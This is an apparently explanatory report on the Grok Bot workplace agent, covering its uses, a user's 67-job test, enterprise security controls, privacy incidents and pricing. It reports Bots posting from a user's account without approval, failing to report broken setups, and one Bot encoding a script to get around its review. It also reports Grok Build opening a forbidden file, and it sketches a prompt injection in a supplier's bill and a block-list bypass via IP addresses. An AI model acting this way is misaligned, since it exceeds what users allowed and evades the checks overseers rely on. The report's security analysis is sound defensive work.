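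Version 1.0 brought Bots to Microsoft Teams in November. The company's Teams administrator has to enable the link and then approve each Bot. These controls weren't in Cursor's guide for administrators in late October.

Bots can also join video calls on Google Meet, Zoom and Microsoft Teams. A Bot listens, transcribes the conversation, writes in the meeting chat when it can help, and does follow-up work. For example, it could turn "Priya will send the budget by Friday" into a reminder. As of 12 November, the feature was available on Team, Enterprise and Ultra plans. A misheard name or date could end up in the follow-up work, so someone who attended should check the task list before the Bot sends it to anyone.

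### Do several agents work better than one?

A team of agents sometimes does better than a single agent, but it depends heavily on the job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, task and team design. Each setup had the same tools and could process a similar amount of text. On a financial analysis task that agents could divide into separate parts, a team with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

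Teams also helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. Once one agent succeeded about 45% of the time, adding more tended to help little or make results worse. Models have improved a lot since then, so one agent may now be enough for many jobs that once seemed to need a team.

The coordinated team in that study resembles a chief of staff with specialists, and the design in which agents talked directly to each other resembles a group chat. Agents that worked separately with nobody checking them amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 under a coordinator. That supports having a Bot or a person check the parts before combining them. But the agents worked on benchmark tasks, without Grok Bot's long-term memory, shared logins or approval cards, so the exact figures probably don't apply to it.

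Extra agents can also be expensive. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reported that such systems typically used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. A lead agent with several helpers beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test, but much of the advantage seemed to come from processing more text. Research is also close to ideal for this approach because helpers can search for different things at the same time. Anthropic considered it a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other.

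For Grok Bot, this suggests using several Bots to research ten competitors, but only one to fill in a long form. The steps of the invoice job have to happen in order, so a second Bot won't speed up a single invoice much, but it may be worth having if it checks the original documents independently.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes 14 kinds of failure in teams of AI agents. The researchers identified them by examining 150 records of agents at work in detail, then used them to label more than 1,600 records from seven systems. Some failures came from badly designed roles or instructions. In others, agents withheld information, ignored each other or drifted from the task, or nobody checked the result properly. Many of the systems were built for programming or mathematics, but a Bot that leaves an order number out of a handoff would be making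 much the same mistake as the agents that withheld information.

Research on agents shared by several people is at an earlier stage. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri et al., 2026) is a qualitative study of a persistent, proactive agent that several teams used at a large technology company. The agent was much more like a Team Bot than those in the benchmark studies, but the study didn't measure whether it improved anyone's work. Its arrival disrupted unwritten rules about how people worked together, and colleagues had to renegotiate how far to trust it and which decisions to keep for themselves. A Team Bot might cause a small problem of this kind by posting a reminder about late work to the whole channel when a colleague would have sent it privately.

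## What do sales, finance and other teams use it for, and how well does it work?

Teams mostly use Grok Bot for routine work across several apps, such as finding possible customers, collecting receipts, answering support tickets and checking code. It is useful but not reliable enough to run unsupervised. In the most detailed public test, a user logged 67 real jobs, and Grok Bot finished 40 of them without help. SpaceXAI has published many examples and some impressive totals, but apparently no success rate.

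### Sales

Much of a Bot's sales work comes before anyone has spoken to the customer. It finds companies that might buy, researches them overnight, and drafts messages for the salesperson to approve in the morning, according to 龙 in *马斯克押注AI代理赛道，SpaceX AI推出Grok Bot，对标Anthropic与OpenAI* ("Musk bets on AI agents"). xAI says in its enterprise post of 3 September that Bots can also watch webinars and podcasts by people at the target companies.

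A sales prospecting Bot leaves every message for the user to approve, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026). Suppose the operations director of a haulage company mentions on a podcast that she is replacing its booking system. The Bot finds the remark, adds her to a list of prospects, and drafts an email about the project for the salesperson to approve. A mock-up in xAI's design essay shows eight introductions waiting in the CRM until the user sends them.

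This is a sensible place for a check, because nobody can take back a sales email. But reading the draft may not be enough, since it will still read well if the Bot has confused two people with the same name. The salesperson should also ask for a link to the podcast and open it.

Salespeople have less time to check a Bot's work during a call, when it can update their slides from live notes so that the next steps appear before the meeting ends. The customer might see a mistake as soon as the salesperson does. Afterwards, a Bot adds notes from the transcript to the customer's record and drafts a follow-up email. SpaceXAI's examples don't mention anyone approving the notes. A wrong budget or date could stay in the record and end up in a sales forecast, so the record is worth checking as well as the email.

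SpaceXAI's own sales team has given three Team Bots the work on either side of that call, as Wang and colleagues described on 27 October:

- **Account Intel Bot** identifies prospects, helps staff prepare for conversations, and keeps the CRM up to date.
- **Quote Bot** produces price proposals and prepares order forms.
- **Deal Bot** helps the deal desk, the staff who review unusual contract terms and approve deals.

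The company's salespeople took to Grok Bot early, partly because it could operate software that other programs had never been able to control reliably, according to GTMnow (2026), in *Grok Bot for GTM Teams*. ("GTM" stands for "go to market", meaning sales and marketing.)

### Finance

In the simplest case, a Bot searches Gmail for receipts and files them in an expense report, which the employee checks for missing or personal purchases. Bots also process invoices that arrive by email. In the example on SpaceXAI's product page, a person sees only the invoices that don't match an order.

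Reviewing vendor spending takes more judgement. SpaceXAI's *Setting Grok Bot loose on procurement* describes how the company gave Grok Bot access to its vendor spending, contracts and usage data to find unused software subscriptions, contracts about to renew unchecked, and supplies that staff kept reordering out of habit.

Suppose the company pays for 100 seats in a design program at $30 a month each, and usage data shows that only 70 people have opened it since the spring. The Bot compares the two figures, finds the renewal date, and reports a possible saving of $10,800 a year. A person then has to find out why 30 seats are idle. Some may belong to people on leave, or to a team that needs the program only for its annual report. The contract may also not allow the company to drop seats until it renews.

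*Building an accounting team with Grok Bot* (Bains, Smerdon and Jenks, 2026) describes five Team Bots that SpaceXAI's accounting team had built by November, which together handle a customer from contract to payment. Provisioning Bot checks the contract and sets up the account. Billing Bot verifies the terms and produces the invoice, and Billing Support Bot answers questions. Cash Applications Bot and Collections Bot work on payments ("cash application" means matching incoming money to invoices). Each Bot is listed on the organisation chart under a human manager.

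These Bots involve a person when something needs judgement or approval, but only if they recognise that it does. If Billing Bot overlooked a clause giving the customer two free months, it would produce a normal-looking invoice without asking anyone. The customer would probably notice first. A fixed rule, such as having a person check the first invoice under every new contract, would catch more of these mistakes.

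Individuals can also use Grok Bot for their own finances. Copes describes a read-only link, launched on 26 September, to bank, card and investment accounts that lets a Bot track spending but not move money. Since 11 October, a Bot has had to ask before sharing bank data elsewhere. SpaceXAI made that change four days after Ancell reported the Slack leak, though the timing may be a coincidence.

### Other teams

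SpaceXAI says the heaviest use is outside engineering. Many of its examples come from sales and finance, but it made the product for other teams too. The launch-day website also had examples for support, recruiting, engineering and operations, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Bot is live* (2026). Only one of the nine sample jobs SpaceXAI published ten days later was in sales. The others included building a website, making art for a game, claiming refunds, and booking jobs for a small business.

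**Recruiting.** A Bot looks for candidates overnight and leaves the recruiter a shortlist, with first messages to review. It also texts candidates to wish them luck and submits interview scorecards based on recordings of the day's calls. SpaceXAI doesn't mention a review of the scorecards. The interviewer should check them, since they could affect who gets the job.

**Marketing.** After a webinar, a Bot collects the audience's questions from Zoom. It then sends notes and draft replies to the salespeople whose customers attended.

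**Engineering.** Bots watch proposed code changes for bugs, security problems and failed tests, and keep each change moving until it is ready for a person to review.

**Customer support.** *How SpaceXSI is using Grok Bot to scale customer support* (2026) describes a trial by the company's own support team. At first, Grok Bot worked on tickets as if it were responsible for them, but it could write only internal notes, and a person had to approve every change. Staff could compare its proposed next step with their own judgement before any customer saw it. As the results improved, the team began recording and evaluating every run to find where a Bot had gone wrong.

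### What the company's figures leave out

SpaceXAI has published several figures on adoption and savings that suggest many people find Grok Bot useful, but none of them measures how often it gets a job right.

| Claim | Date in 2026 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of organisations have adopted Grok Bot | 3 September | How many people use it in each, and for how much work |
| Legora, Supermicro and ServiceTitan are customers | 3 September | What each one uses it for, and with what results |
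| Users have created "[millions]" of Bots | 3 September | The actual number, and how many Bots are still in use |
| A procurement Bot found tens of thousands of dollars in savings | 3 September | The period, the cost of finding them, and the total spending it examined |
| Grok Bot found more than $100,000 in direct savings | 4 September | Whether this includes the savings announced the day before |
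| Support tickets rose 175% with no new hires | 22 September | Whether customers were as satisfied as before |

The first claim appeared on the day Grok Bot opened to enterprises, so the "thousands of organisations" must have come mostly from smaller team plans, individual subscriptions and early access. An organisation might count as an adopter even if only one small team was using Grok Bot.

The square brackets around "millions" are in the original post and look like a placeholder that somebody meant to replace or confirm before publication. The firmest available count is of users, not Bots. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told analysts on 20 October that Grok Bot had reached 800,000 paid weekly users earlier that month, twice as many as in September (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*).

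That makes "millions" of Bots believable. Two million Bots among roughly 400,000 September users would be five each, and SpaceXAI encourages people to create a specialist for every job. Trial users may also have created some. But "paid" may only mean that someone pays for a subscription that includes Grok Bot, and they could have subscribed for Cursor's coding tool. It's also unclear how much a person has to do in a week to count as a user. Some of the growth probably came from SpaceXAI adding Grok Bot to cheaper plans at the end of August.

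SpaceXAI's support figures sound the most impressive. The team says tickets rose 175%, to 2.75 times the earlier number, and estimates that it might have hired 200 more people without Grok Bot. Handling that increase without new staff would be a real achievement, but SpaceXAI and Cursor had just merged their support teams, and it's unclear whether the earlier number covered both. The team also says it has resolved tickets for as little as $0.20 to $0.30 each, compared with $1 to $4 for other AI support tools.

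The cost of 20 cents per ticket is a best case. SpaceXAI sets this price for its own product, and it doesn't seem to include the staff who set up and check the Bots. In November, Musk said that serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably" expensive relative to revenue, so the computing behind such a ticket may have cost SpaceXAI more than 20 cents.

### A log of 67 jobs

The best evidence from outside the company is *Grok Bot after 67 real jobs*, by VelvetShark, who had been running OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers, since January. VelvetShark describes moving that work to Grok Bot for five days and logging every job with a result that could be checked. VelvetShark used the free trial for about two hours, then paid for a Cursor Ultra subscription.

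| Result | Jobs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finished without help | 40 | 60% |
| Finished after help | 14 | 21% |
| Partly finished | 5 | 7% |
| Failed or cancelled | 8 | 12% |

VelvetShark also says that 50 of the 67 jobs needed no intervention, but Grok Bot didn't finish ten of those. The 40 jobs it finished without help, or 60% of the total, are the fairer measure of how often a user could hand over a job and get it back done.

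In one of the easier jobs, the user sent a single line asking for somewhere to repair jewellery. The Bot in charge wrote a research Bot a full brief that specified the neighbourhood and a preference for established, owner-run shops. It took these details from nearly 4,000 personal notes that the user had copied to the hosted computer. The research Bot found four shops, and the user got a short answer with a recommendation.

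Three problems appeared on the first day. X blocked the hosted computer from signing in because its traffic came from a data centre, even though X and Grok Bot belong to the same company. The user fixed this in about 20 minutes by routing the traffic through a home computer. Later, updates to the hosted computer removed the routing software and the program that synced the notes, and the Bots didn't tell anyone.

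The third problem was more worrying. A Bot that was supposed to read a post on X ran the wrong command and published one from the user's account. The user deleted it within minutes and had another Bot build a block on unapproved posts. Even so, a routine that Grok Bot listed as interrupted later published a post on a separate Instagram page, and the user couldn't work out which process had sent it.

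Auto Review did well in this test, though it evidently didn't stop the post on X. It blocked actions in about ten jobs, including an upload that would have made private data public, and VelvetShark thought every block was right. Once, it caught a Bot encoding a script to get around the review. No attacker was involved, much as in the cases Anthropic reported with its own models.

The research Bot behaved better when it got stuck. When a service that supplied figures on search terms failed partway through a job, the Bot reported the problem instead of making up numbers. It finished once the user fixed the connection. VelvetShark saw this more than once and valued it highly, because many agents hand over work that only looks finished.

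After five days, VelvetShark was happy to let Grok Bot handle research, monitoring and work with files, but kept anything involving money, publishing without approval or changes to shared code on their own computer. SpaceXAI's accounting team lets Bots produce invoices and handle collections. However, the company can build and monitor those Bots with help from the people who make the product, so a small business may not be able to do the same safely.

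This log comes from one user, who chose the jobs and judged the results. Another agent was already doing many of the jobs, so those were suited to an agent. The log doesn't compare Grok Bot's results with OpenClaw's on the same jobs. A finance department might do much better or worse than 60%.

### Other hands-on accounts

Dan McAteer used Grok Bot for about five days with a Cursor Pro+ account and wrote about it for Latent Space. He asked one Bot for a daily news briefing based on his interests on X. Another Bot checked Freshdesk, a support service, for new tickets every 15 minutes. Grok Bot had no connector for Freshdesk, so he signed in through the hosted computer's browser, which let the Bot check the site on its own. He created an engineering Bot that chose among three coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, depending on the task.

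McAteer was most impressed by how little setup this took. He could connect an app with a few clicks, and he didn't have to maintain a computer for the agent. His copy of OpenClaw runs on a desktop in his basement and goes offline whenever a storm cuts the power.

His main complaints were that he couldn't choose a smaller, faster model for simple tasks, and that each Bot handled unrelated tasks in a single conversation, which made it hard to tell which instructions still applied. By the end he used Grok Bot every day for administration, summaries and project management, but not as his main agent. He doubted that it would soon write most of an engineer's code. He didn't count successes and failures, so his account is better evidence of the product's convenience than of its accuracy.

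Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, tested Grok Bot for several weeks and said that its coordination of several agents "worked out of the box", according to Forkast. The article appeared in mid-August, within days of the public beta, so he must have had early access. His experience may not be typical, because early testers often get more help than ordinary customers and companies tend to choose people who are likely to be interested. His main criticism was that Grok Bot chose the model automatically and, during his test, didn't choose very well, though he had heard that this had since improved.

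Copes's guide is useful for setting up a job, but it doesn't test how often jobs succeed. Some of his best advice comes from Lauren Tan, who now works on Grok Bot. She suggests telling a Bot which source to trust when two disagree, and what counts as finished. For example, a booking isn't finished until the appointment is saved, even if the confirmation email has gone out.

*Early impressions of Grok Bot*, by the agency Mostly Serious, is also positive. Its author gives most work to a chief-of-staff Bot and argues that agents catch some of each other's mistakes before the user sees them. This is plausible, but the author offers it only as an impression.

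These accounts largely agree that Grok Bot is easy to start with and good at small administrative jobs, but needs more supervision for difficult coding and actions that are hard to undo. However, all of these people chose to try a new AI agent and are comfortable with technology. An accountant or recruiter who had never used one might find it harder to notice when a Bot had gone wrong.

### Has anyone measured its performance?

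Nobody seems to have published a measured success rate, error rate or time saving for Grok Bot. Forkast noted in August that SpaceXAI had released no benchmark results. In SpaceXAI's launch post, a sales employee who had stopped checking a Bot's work says they feel "2-3x more efficient", which is the closest thing to a reported time saving. The employee gives no hours or task counts, and any time later spent fixing unnoticed errors would reduce the gain.

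Grok Bot probably uses the Grok 4.6 model. Michael Tsai's blog quotes the testing company Artificial Analysis, which found in August that Grok 4.6 scored five points higher than Grok 4.5 and 23 points higher than Grok 4.3 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. This result put SpaceXAI level with OpenAI and behind only Anthropic. SpaceXAI released a newer model, Grok 4.7, on 21 September.

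The index doesn't measure Grok Bot itself, though a better model should improve it. Grok Bot chooses among models, so one model's score may not apply to a particular job. The model also depends on the software around it. Even with a perfect score, Grok 4.6 could still have been unable to sign in to X from a blocked address or use a program that an update had deleted. A computer-use benchmark, which tests whether an agent can complete set tasks on a screen, would also leave out much of this. These tests usually start from a clean machine, while a Bot works with months of memory, expired logins and a user who may take hours to answer an approval card.

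A fair test would have Grok Bot do a fixed set of office jobs several times each, and have someone check the finished records. It would also count the minutes people spent helping Grok Bot and correcting its work. SpaceXAI's support team already evaluates every run, so the company probably has some of this information.

Version 1.0 may well work better than the earlier versions that VelvetShark, McAteer and Shumer tested. In November, SpaceXAI said that Bots now used fewer resources and were faster and more reliable in the browser and at complex work such as writing documents and building presentations. Newer models make these gains quite likely, but we can't tell how large they are without success rates from before and after the release. Copes updated his guide after the release and still calls the browser "far more fragile" than a connector.

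## What did companies get when Grok Bot opened to enterprises?

Enterprises got controls over who can use Grok Bot, which sites it can reach and what it records. Most of the important ones are off, or at their loosest setting, until an administrator changes them. Companies on Cursor's Teams plans don't get most of them.

### From the waitlist to the release

When the beta launched on 11 August 2026, enterprises could only join a waitlist. SpaceXAI extended access to all Cursor Teams plans on 21 August, then to Grok and Cursor Enterprise customers on 3 September. According to xAI, Enterprise customers could use Grok Bot free for two weeks and invite their whole organisation, including people without a seat.

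The invitation probably mattered more than the free usage. Companies had mostly bought Cursor for their programmers, while Grok Bot's heaviest use is outside engineering. Sales and finance staff could now try it before anyone bought them a seat. But a large company's security review could easily take up the whole two weeks.

Many of the controls existed before Grok Bot opened to enterprises. Cursor's guide of 2 September already described a network policy, a record of Bots' actions and a switch to turn Grok Bot off for a whole organisation. On 3 September, Cursor added separate pages for security reviewers and marked which controls were only for Enterprise customers, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). A company on a Teams plan that read the guide on 2 September could reasonably have expected to get the network policy too.

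As of 12 November, Grok Bot was off on Enterprise plans until an administrator turned it on, and the administrator could limit it to certain groups. On Teams plans, it was on for every member, with no switch to turn it off.

### The controls and their defaults

This is how the main controls stood on 12 November, according to xAI.

| What the control limits | Setting | Plan | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
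| Who may use Bots | Enable Grok Bot | Enterprise | Off |
| Which sites the hosted computers can reach | Network Controls | Enterprise | All sites |
| Which connectors members can use | Connector policy | Teams and Enterprise | Same as the team's policy in Cursor |
| Whether the list of allowed sites also covers connectors | Apply to MCP servers | Enterprise | Off |
| Whether members can turn off Auto Review | Enforce Auto-review | Enterprise | They can |
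| What Bots may do on members' own machines | Execution on Local Computer | Teams and Enterprise | Each member chooses |
| Whether Grok Bot records what Bots do | Action Recording | Enterprise | Off |
| How long Grok Bot keeps data | Data retention | Enterprise | No automatic deletion |

If an Enterprise administrator enables Grok Bot and changes nothing else, Bots can open any website, members can switch off Auto Review, and Grok Bot keeps no record of individual actions. xAI's recommended settings for security-sensitive companies restrict network access and enforce Auto Review. They don't include Action Recording, even though an investigator would want those records after an incident.

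Administrators can adjust many of these settings for one group, such as the finance department, but mostly only to loosen them. A company that wants stricter rules for finance than for sales therefore has to make the strict rules its general policy and relax them for sales. A group's network policy, however, can be looser or stricter than the team's, and a person in two groups gets the stricter of the two groups' policies.

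### Why blocking a service takes more than one setting

If an administrator blocks only the Google Drive connector, Bots can still open Drive's website, because the connector policy doesn't apply to websites.

The opposite mistake is easier to miss. An administrator can set up an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations that makes Grok Bot refuse all others, and leave Drive off it. The browser can then no longer open Drive, but the connector still works. Requests through a remote connector leave from Cursor's servers, not from the hosted computer, so the allowlist doesn't affect them. The administrator also has to turn on "Apply to MCP servers". (Connectors that run as programs on the hosted computer already have to follow the network policy.)

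With that switch on, Grok Bot refuses any remote connector whose addresses aren't all on the list. These addresses often differ from the ones staff know. Gmail's connector, for example, uses `gmail.googleapis.com`, so it will stop working if the administrator has allowed only the Gmail website. The connectors for Outlook, OneDrive and Microsoft Teams all use `graph.microsoft.com`, so the allowlist can't permit Outlook and refuse OneDrive. Administrators have to use the connector policy for that.

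By 12 November, administrators could instead block up to 50 named sites and allow all others. This mode covers remote connectors without the extra switch, though it is otherwise the weaker option. xAI calls it "best effort, not a security boundary".

The block is weak because it checks only site names. A name such as `example.com` stands for a numerical IP address, and Grok Bot lets through requests that go directly to the address. Bots can run terminal commands, so one that had followed a prompt injection could get around the block this way. Some apps and encrypted connections can get past it too.

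A block list is still useful for keeping Bots off a site they might open by accident. But it also makes the tool that Bots use to read web pages without the browser stop running the pages' scripts, so some pages come back empty. For a blocked site, the browser shows a connection error instead of a message about the block, so staff may report it as a fault.

### One configuration for a finance team

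Consider a company whose finance team has eight people and uses Gmail and the accounting program QuickBooks Online. It wants Bots to enter suppliers' bills but not pay them. With the controls available in November, its administrator could set this up as follows:

1. Enable Grok Bot for the finance group only. Nobody else uses it yet, so the general settings can be strict from the start.
2. Permit the Gmail and QuickBooks connectors and block all others.
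3. Choose the "Team Allowlist Only" network mode and add the suppliers' portals. Leave out the bank and the QuickBooks website.
4. Add the five addresses that the two connectors need, then turn on "Apply to MCP servers".
5. Enforce Auto Review, with Ask first rules for payments, changes to a supplier's bank details, and email to anyone outside the company.
6. Set work on members' own machines to "Never allow".
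7. Turn on Action Recording and send the records to the company's own log system.

One of the four QuickBooks addresses belongs to Merge, a company that links business programs, rather than to Intuit, which makes QuickBooks. A security reviewer may want to ask what data passes through Merge. The finance team should connect QuickBooks through an account with only the permissions the job needs, because none of the settings above changes what that account can do.

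Suppose a supplier's bill contains hidden instructions for the Bot to upload the customer list to a file-sharing site. Even if the Bot tried, the upload would fail, because the site isn't on the allowlist and the hosted computer can't reach it. If the instructions were to email the list instead, the allowlist wouldn't help, because the company has permitted Gmail. A person should still get to decide whether to send the email, both because the Bot prepares a draft by default and because of the rule about outside email.

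If sales later wants Grok Bot, the administrator can give that group a wider network policy. But sales can't opt out of the connector switch, so the administrator would also have to allow the addresses of the connectors sales needs.

### What a company can check afterwards

Enterprise customers have an audit log that covers administration and security, such as who created a Bot, connected an app or changed a member's access. A separate record, called Action Recording, covers what the Bots did.

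If the finance team found a bill in QuickBooks with the wrong amount, the audit log could show who connected QuickBooks. Action Recording could show that a Bot sent QuickBooks a request that morning, whether the request succeeded, and whether a person or Auto Review had allowed it. Action Recording wouldn't show the amount, because it leaves out the contents of requests.

To get the amount, the company would have to export the contents as well. Cursor's *OpenTelemetry Export* describes how to send records to a company's own log system using OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such records. As of 19 November, administrators could include the text of users' messages and Bots' replies. With a separate setting, they could also include what a Bot sent through a connector and what came back, but only for connectors that run on Cursor's servers. If the Bot had typed the bill into the QuickBooks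 website, the export wouldn't include what it typed, so the finance configuration leaves that website off the allowlist.

Cursor keeps recorded actions for 90 days, but customers get them through the export, not the audit log page. The export doesn't include anything from before the company set it up. A company that waits until after an incident to set it up may therefore have no record of the incident to read, even if it had already paid for Action Recording and turned it on.

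The drawback of exporting messages is that it copies employees' conversations with their Bots into another system. Cursor removes email addresses and anything it recognises as a password or key, but warns that it can't catch every secret. The export also cuts off each side of a connector request after 8 kilobytes, which is enough for a bill but not for a long report.

The recorded actions also include each approval request and how long it was pending. A company could use this to see whether people were approving payments within a second or two, which would suggest they weren't reading the cards.

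### Screening what reaches the model

Action Recording only helps after something has happened, but *inference hooks* let a company check material before a model reads it. Grok Bot sends each model request to a security server that the company runs or uses through a security vendor. The request includes any web pages, emails or other material the Bot has collected for it, and the server allows or refuses the request.

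A company could use this to stop customers' card numbers from reaching a model, or to catch a known prompt injection in a supplier's bill. New hooks start in "Shadow mode", which logs what the server would have refused but doesn't block it, so the company can see how often its checks would interrupt ordinary work.

A hook checks what goes into the model but doesn't check what the Bot then does, so a harmless request can still lead to a wrong payment. In November, hooks were a very new feature, in beta for all Enterprise customers. On 25 October, xAI told customers that it had no dedicated tools for preventing data loss, but by 2 November Cursor's security FAQ described the hooks.

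### Training, retention and location

If a company turns on Privacy Mode, nobody trains AI models on its data. A reply in an August forum thread, *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*, confirms that this includes xAI. Under Cursor's agreements, outside model providers also don't keep prompts or answers, though they may store data that their abuse checks flag. An older setting, Privacy Mode (Legacy), doesn't allow any storage, so it blocks Grok Bot.

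A Bot needs to store files and memories to do its job, and until late October companies couldn't set a limit on how long it kept them. By 12 November, Enterprise administrators could choose automatic deletion for:

- Bots that nobody has messaged for 60 to 365 days, along with their memories, skills and routines;
- hosted computers and their files, when nobody has messaged any of the user's Bots for 30 to 365 days;
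- individual messages and attachments older than 30 to 365 days.

Deleted data can't be recovered. The deletion settings for Bots and computers seem to depend on messages from people, not on whether a Bot is working, so a finance Bot that closes the books every month without anyone messaging it might count as unused. A Bot's owner gets an email 30 days before deletion and can keep the Bot by sending it a message. Grok Bot gives no warning before it deletes old messages.

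All hosted computers are in the United States, but a model elsewhere could still process a company's data. Cursor has a separate programme that keeps processing and storage in the country. Between late October and 2 November, it began covering Grok Bot by default for enrolled companies. Cursor's *privacy and data governance* lists exceptions, including the outside service that handles sign-in. In July, before Grok Bot launched, Cursor's regional programme added 10% to the price of eligible models, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026).

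Grok Bot can't meet the needs of a company that has to keep its data in Europe or on its own premises. As of 23 November, customers couldn't run it on their own servers or supply their own version of the hosted computer. Enterprise customers could install their own security software on Cursor's machines, which helps with monitoring, but Cursor still controls the machines.

### What the ISO certificates mean

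Cursor, whose legal name is Anysphere, holds two certificates that cover Grok Bot, both from the auditor Schellman. One is for ISO/IEC 27001, a standard on how an organisation manages information security, and the other is for ISO/IEC 42001, on how it manages the AI it builds and runs.

These certificates are worth having because they mean an outside auditor has examined how the company assesses risks, assigns responsibility and deals with problems. But they certify the company's management processes, not the safety of a particular product, and they don't show how often a Bot makes a mistake or follows a planted instruction. Grok Bot was within their scope on 2 September, two months before the news of the eight weaknesses that Profero found. To learn about weaknesses like those, a buyer would need to see the results of a security test.

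### Did the company answer eWeek's criticism?

The day after launch, eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026) called enterprise controls the biggest unanswered question. It reported that SpaceXAI had published no documentation specific to Grok Bot on several subjects a business would need to understand.

The complaint was a little unfair about approvals, since documentation covering them had appeared on launch day, according to Tech Dev Notes. The rest was reasonable because the product signs in to customer databases. The company has since answered most of it.

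| Subject | Later documentation | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | By 2 September: Bots act as their user, and connector tokens stay on Cursor's servers | Connectors that a team manages may use a shared account |
| Action logs | By 2 September: audit logs and Action Recording | Teams plans have neither |
| Approvals | By 25 October: administrators can enforce Auto Review | Teams plans can't enforce it |
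| Memory and routines | By 12 November: automatic deletion of unused Bots, with their memories and routines | Users can't see a full list of a personal Bot's memories |
| Retention | By 12 November: time limits for Bots, computers and messages | Enterprise only, and off by default |
| Undoing mistakes | Approval doesn't reverse work that a Bot has already done | No general way to undo a Bot's actions |

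The last gap is the most serious because if a Bot overwrites 200 customer records, the company has to rely on whatever history or backup its customer database keeps. Customers also can't restore a hosted computer to an earlier state. No vendor could promise to undo everything, since a sent email can't be taken back, but a company should find out how it would restore its important records before it lets a Bot edit them.

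SpaceXAI's enterprise terms from May generally allowed the company to keep data for no more than 30 days after a session. Those terms don't seem to apply to Grok Bot, at least for people who sign in with a Cursor account. The August forum reply says that xAI's general legal pages cover xAI's own products, and it refers users to Cursor's privacy policy. Grok Bot's data agreement also has a 30-day limit, but it starts when a customer asks for deletion in writing after the service ends. Until then, files can stay on the hosted computer indefinitely unless someone deletes them.

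### What happened with Grok Build

eWeek also mentioned that Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding agent, had uploaded developers' full code repositories to cloud storage. This is correct, and the details are worse than that short remark suggests.

On 12 July 2026, a researcher called cereblab published an analysis of the data that Grok Build sent over the network. Grok Build had been uploading entire Git repositories, which can include every earlier version of a project and passwords saved by mistake. The researcher recovered a file from the upload that the agent had been told not to open, according to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that in one test, Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes, over 26,000 times the 192 kilobytes that the task needed.

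SpaceXAI stopped the uploads, and Musk promised that the company would delete everything it had collected. The company said that Grok Build had kept data by default during its early beta, but that it had respected the choice of users who turned this off. The Next Web, however, cites several reports that the privacy setting did nothing. The company also published Grok Build's code. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) describes remnants of the upload feature in the code, which seemed to be disabled. As of July, nobody outside the company had confirmed the deletion, and it was unclear how many users the uploads had affected.

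None of this shows that Grok Bot mishandles data. It is a different product that runs on Cursor's systems, and Cursor was still a separate company in July. But the episode is relevant to how far customers should rely on a privacy setting. Grok Build ran on developers' own machines, so a researcher could intercept its traffic and see what it sent. Grok Bot does most of its work on computers that Cursor operates, where an outsider would find it much harder to run the same test. Enterprise customers get a partial view through inference hooks and exported logs, but everyone else has to trust what the company tells them.

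## What does Grok Bot cost, and how has the price changed?

SpaceXAI sells Grok Bot only as part of broader subscriptions. As of late November 2026, the cheapest one for a new customer cost $30 a month. At launch in August, the cheapest individual plan cost $200. The entry price fell to $20 within 15 days as SpaceXAI added Grok Bot to cheaper plans, then rose to $30 for most new customers in October. Each plan includes a limited amount of work per week, but SpaceXAI doesn't seem to have published how much.

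### The cheapest ways in

The table covers plans that come with a weekly Grok Bot allowance. Prices are per month, before tax.

| Date in 2026 | Plans that gained access | Cheapest way in |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra, Cursor Teams Premium | Teams Premium, $120 a seat |
| 21 August | SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+, Cursor Teams Standard | Teams Standard, $40 a seat |
| 26 August | SuperGrok, Cursor Pro | Cursor Pro, $20 |
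| 12 October | Premium, Super and Ultra on The X Subscription | Premium, $30 for new customers; existing Cursor Pro subscribers can keep their $20 plan |

Articles give different launch prices because they describe different plans. Constellation Research reported that Grok Bot started at $120 a month. Hall, in *SpaceXAI expands Grok Bot to iPad as access expands to cheaper plans*, wrote that it "initially required" a $300 subscription. That was presumably SuperGrok Heavy, the most expensive of the three launch plans, so nobody had to pay $300. eesel AI's *Grok Bot pricing 2026*, published the day after launch, also lists Cursor Teams Standard, whose members could use a trial or pay as they went but got no weekly allowance.

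SpaceXAI widened access twice in August under the same headline, so the dates are easy to mix up. Its post of 21 August listed SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and all Cursor Teams plans. The company's news list later dated a post with the same title to 26 August, and that post listed SuperGrok, Cursor Pro and all Cursor Teams plans. Tech Dev Notes recorded the first change in the documentation on 21 August, with Teams Standard already included, though the newer post alone could suggest that Teams Standard was added on 26 August.

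### Did Grok Bot get cheaper?

Grok Bot became cheaper to start using, but the price of a given amount of work didn't necessarily fall, because each cheaper plan came with a smaller allowance. An edition of Cursor's *Plans and billing* from 25 October ranks the allowances as "weekly usage" for Pro, "generous" weekly usage for Pro+, and the "highest" for Ultra. It gives no numbers, so a subscriber paying a tenth of the Ultra price couldn't tell whether they were getting a tenth of the work.

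Someone who wants a Bot to file receipts once a week could pay less in September than in August, because a small allowance may be enough. Someone who needed the full Cursor Ultra allowance still needed Ultra. Teams Standard members gained some Grok Bot usage, which their seats had not previously included.

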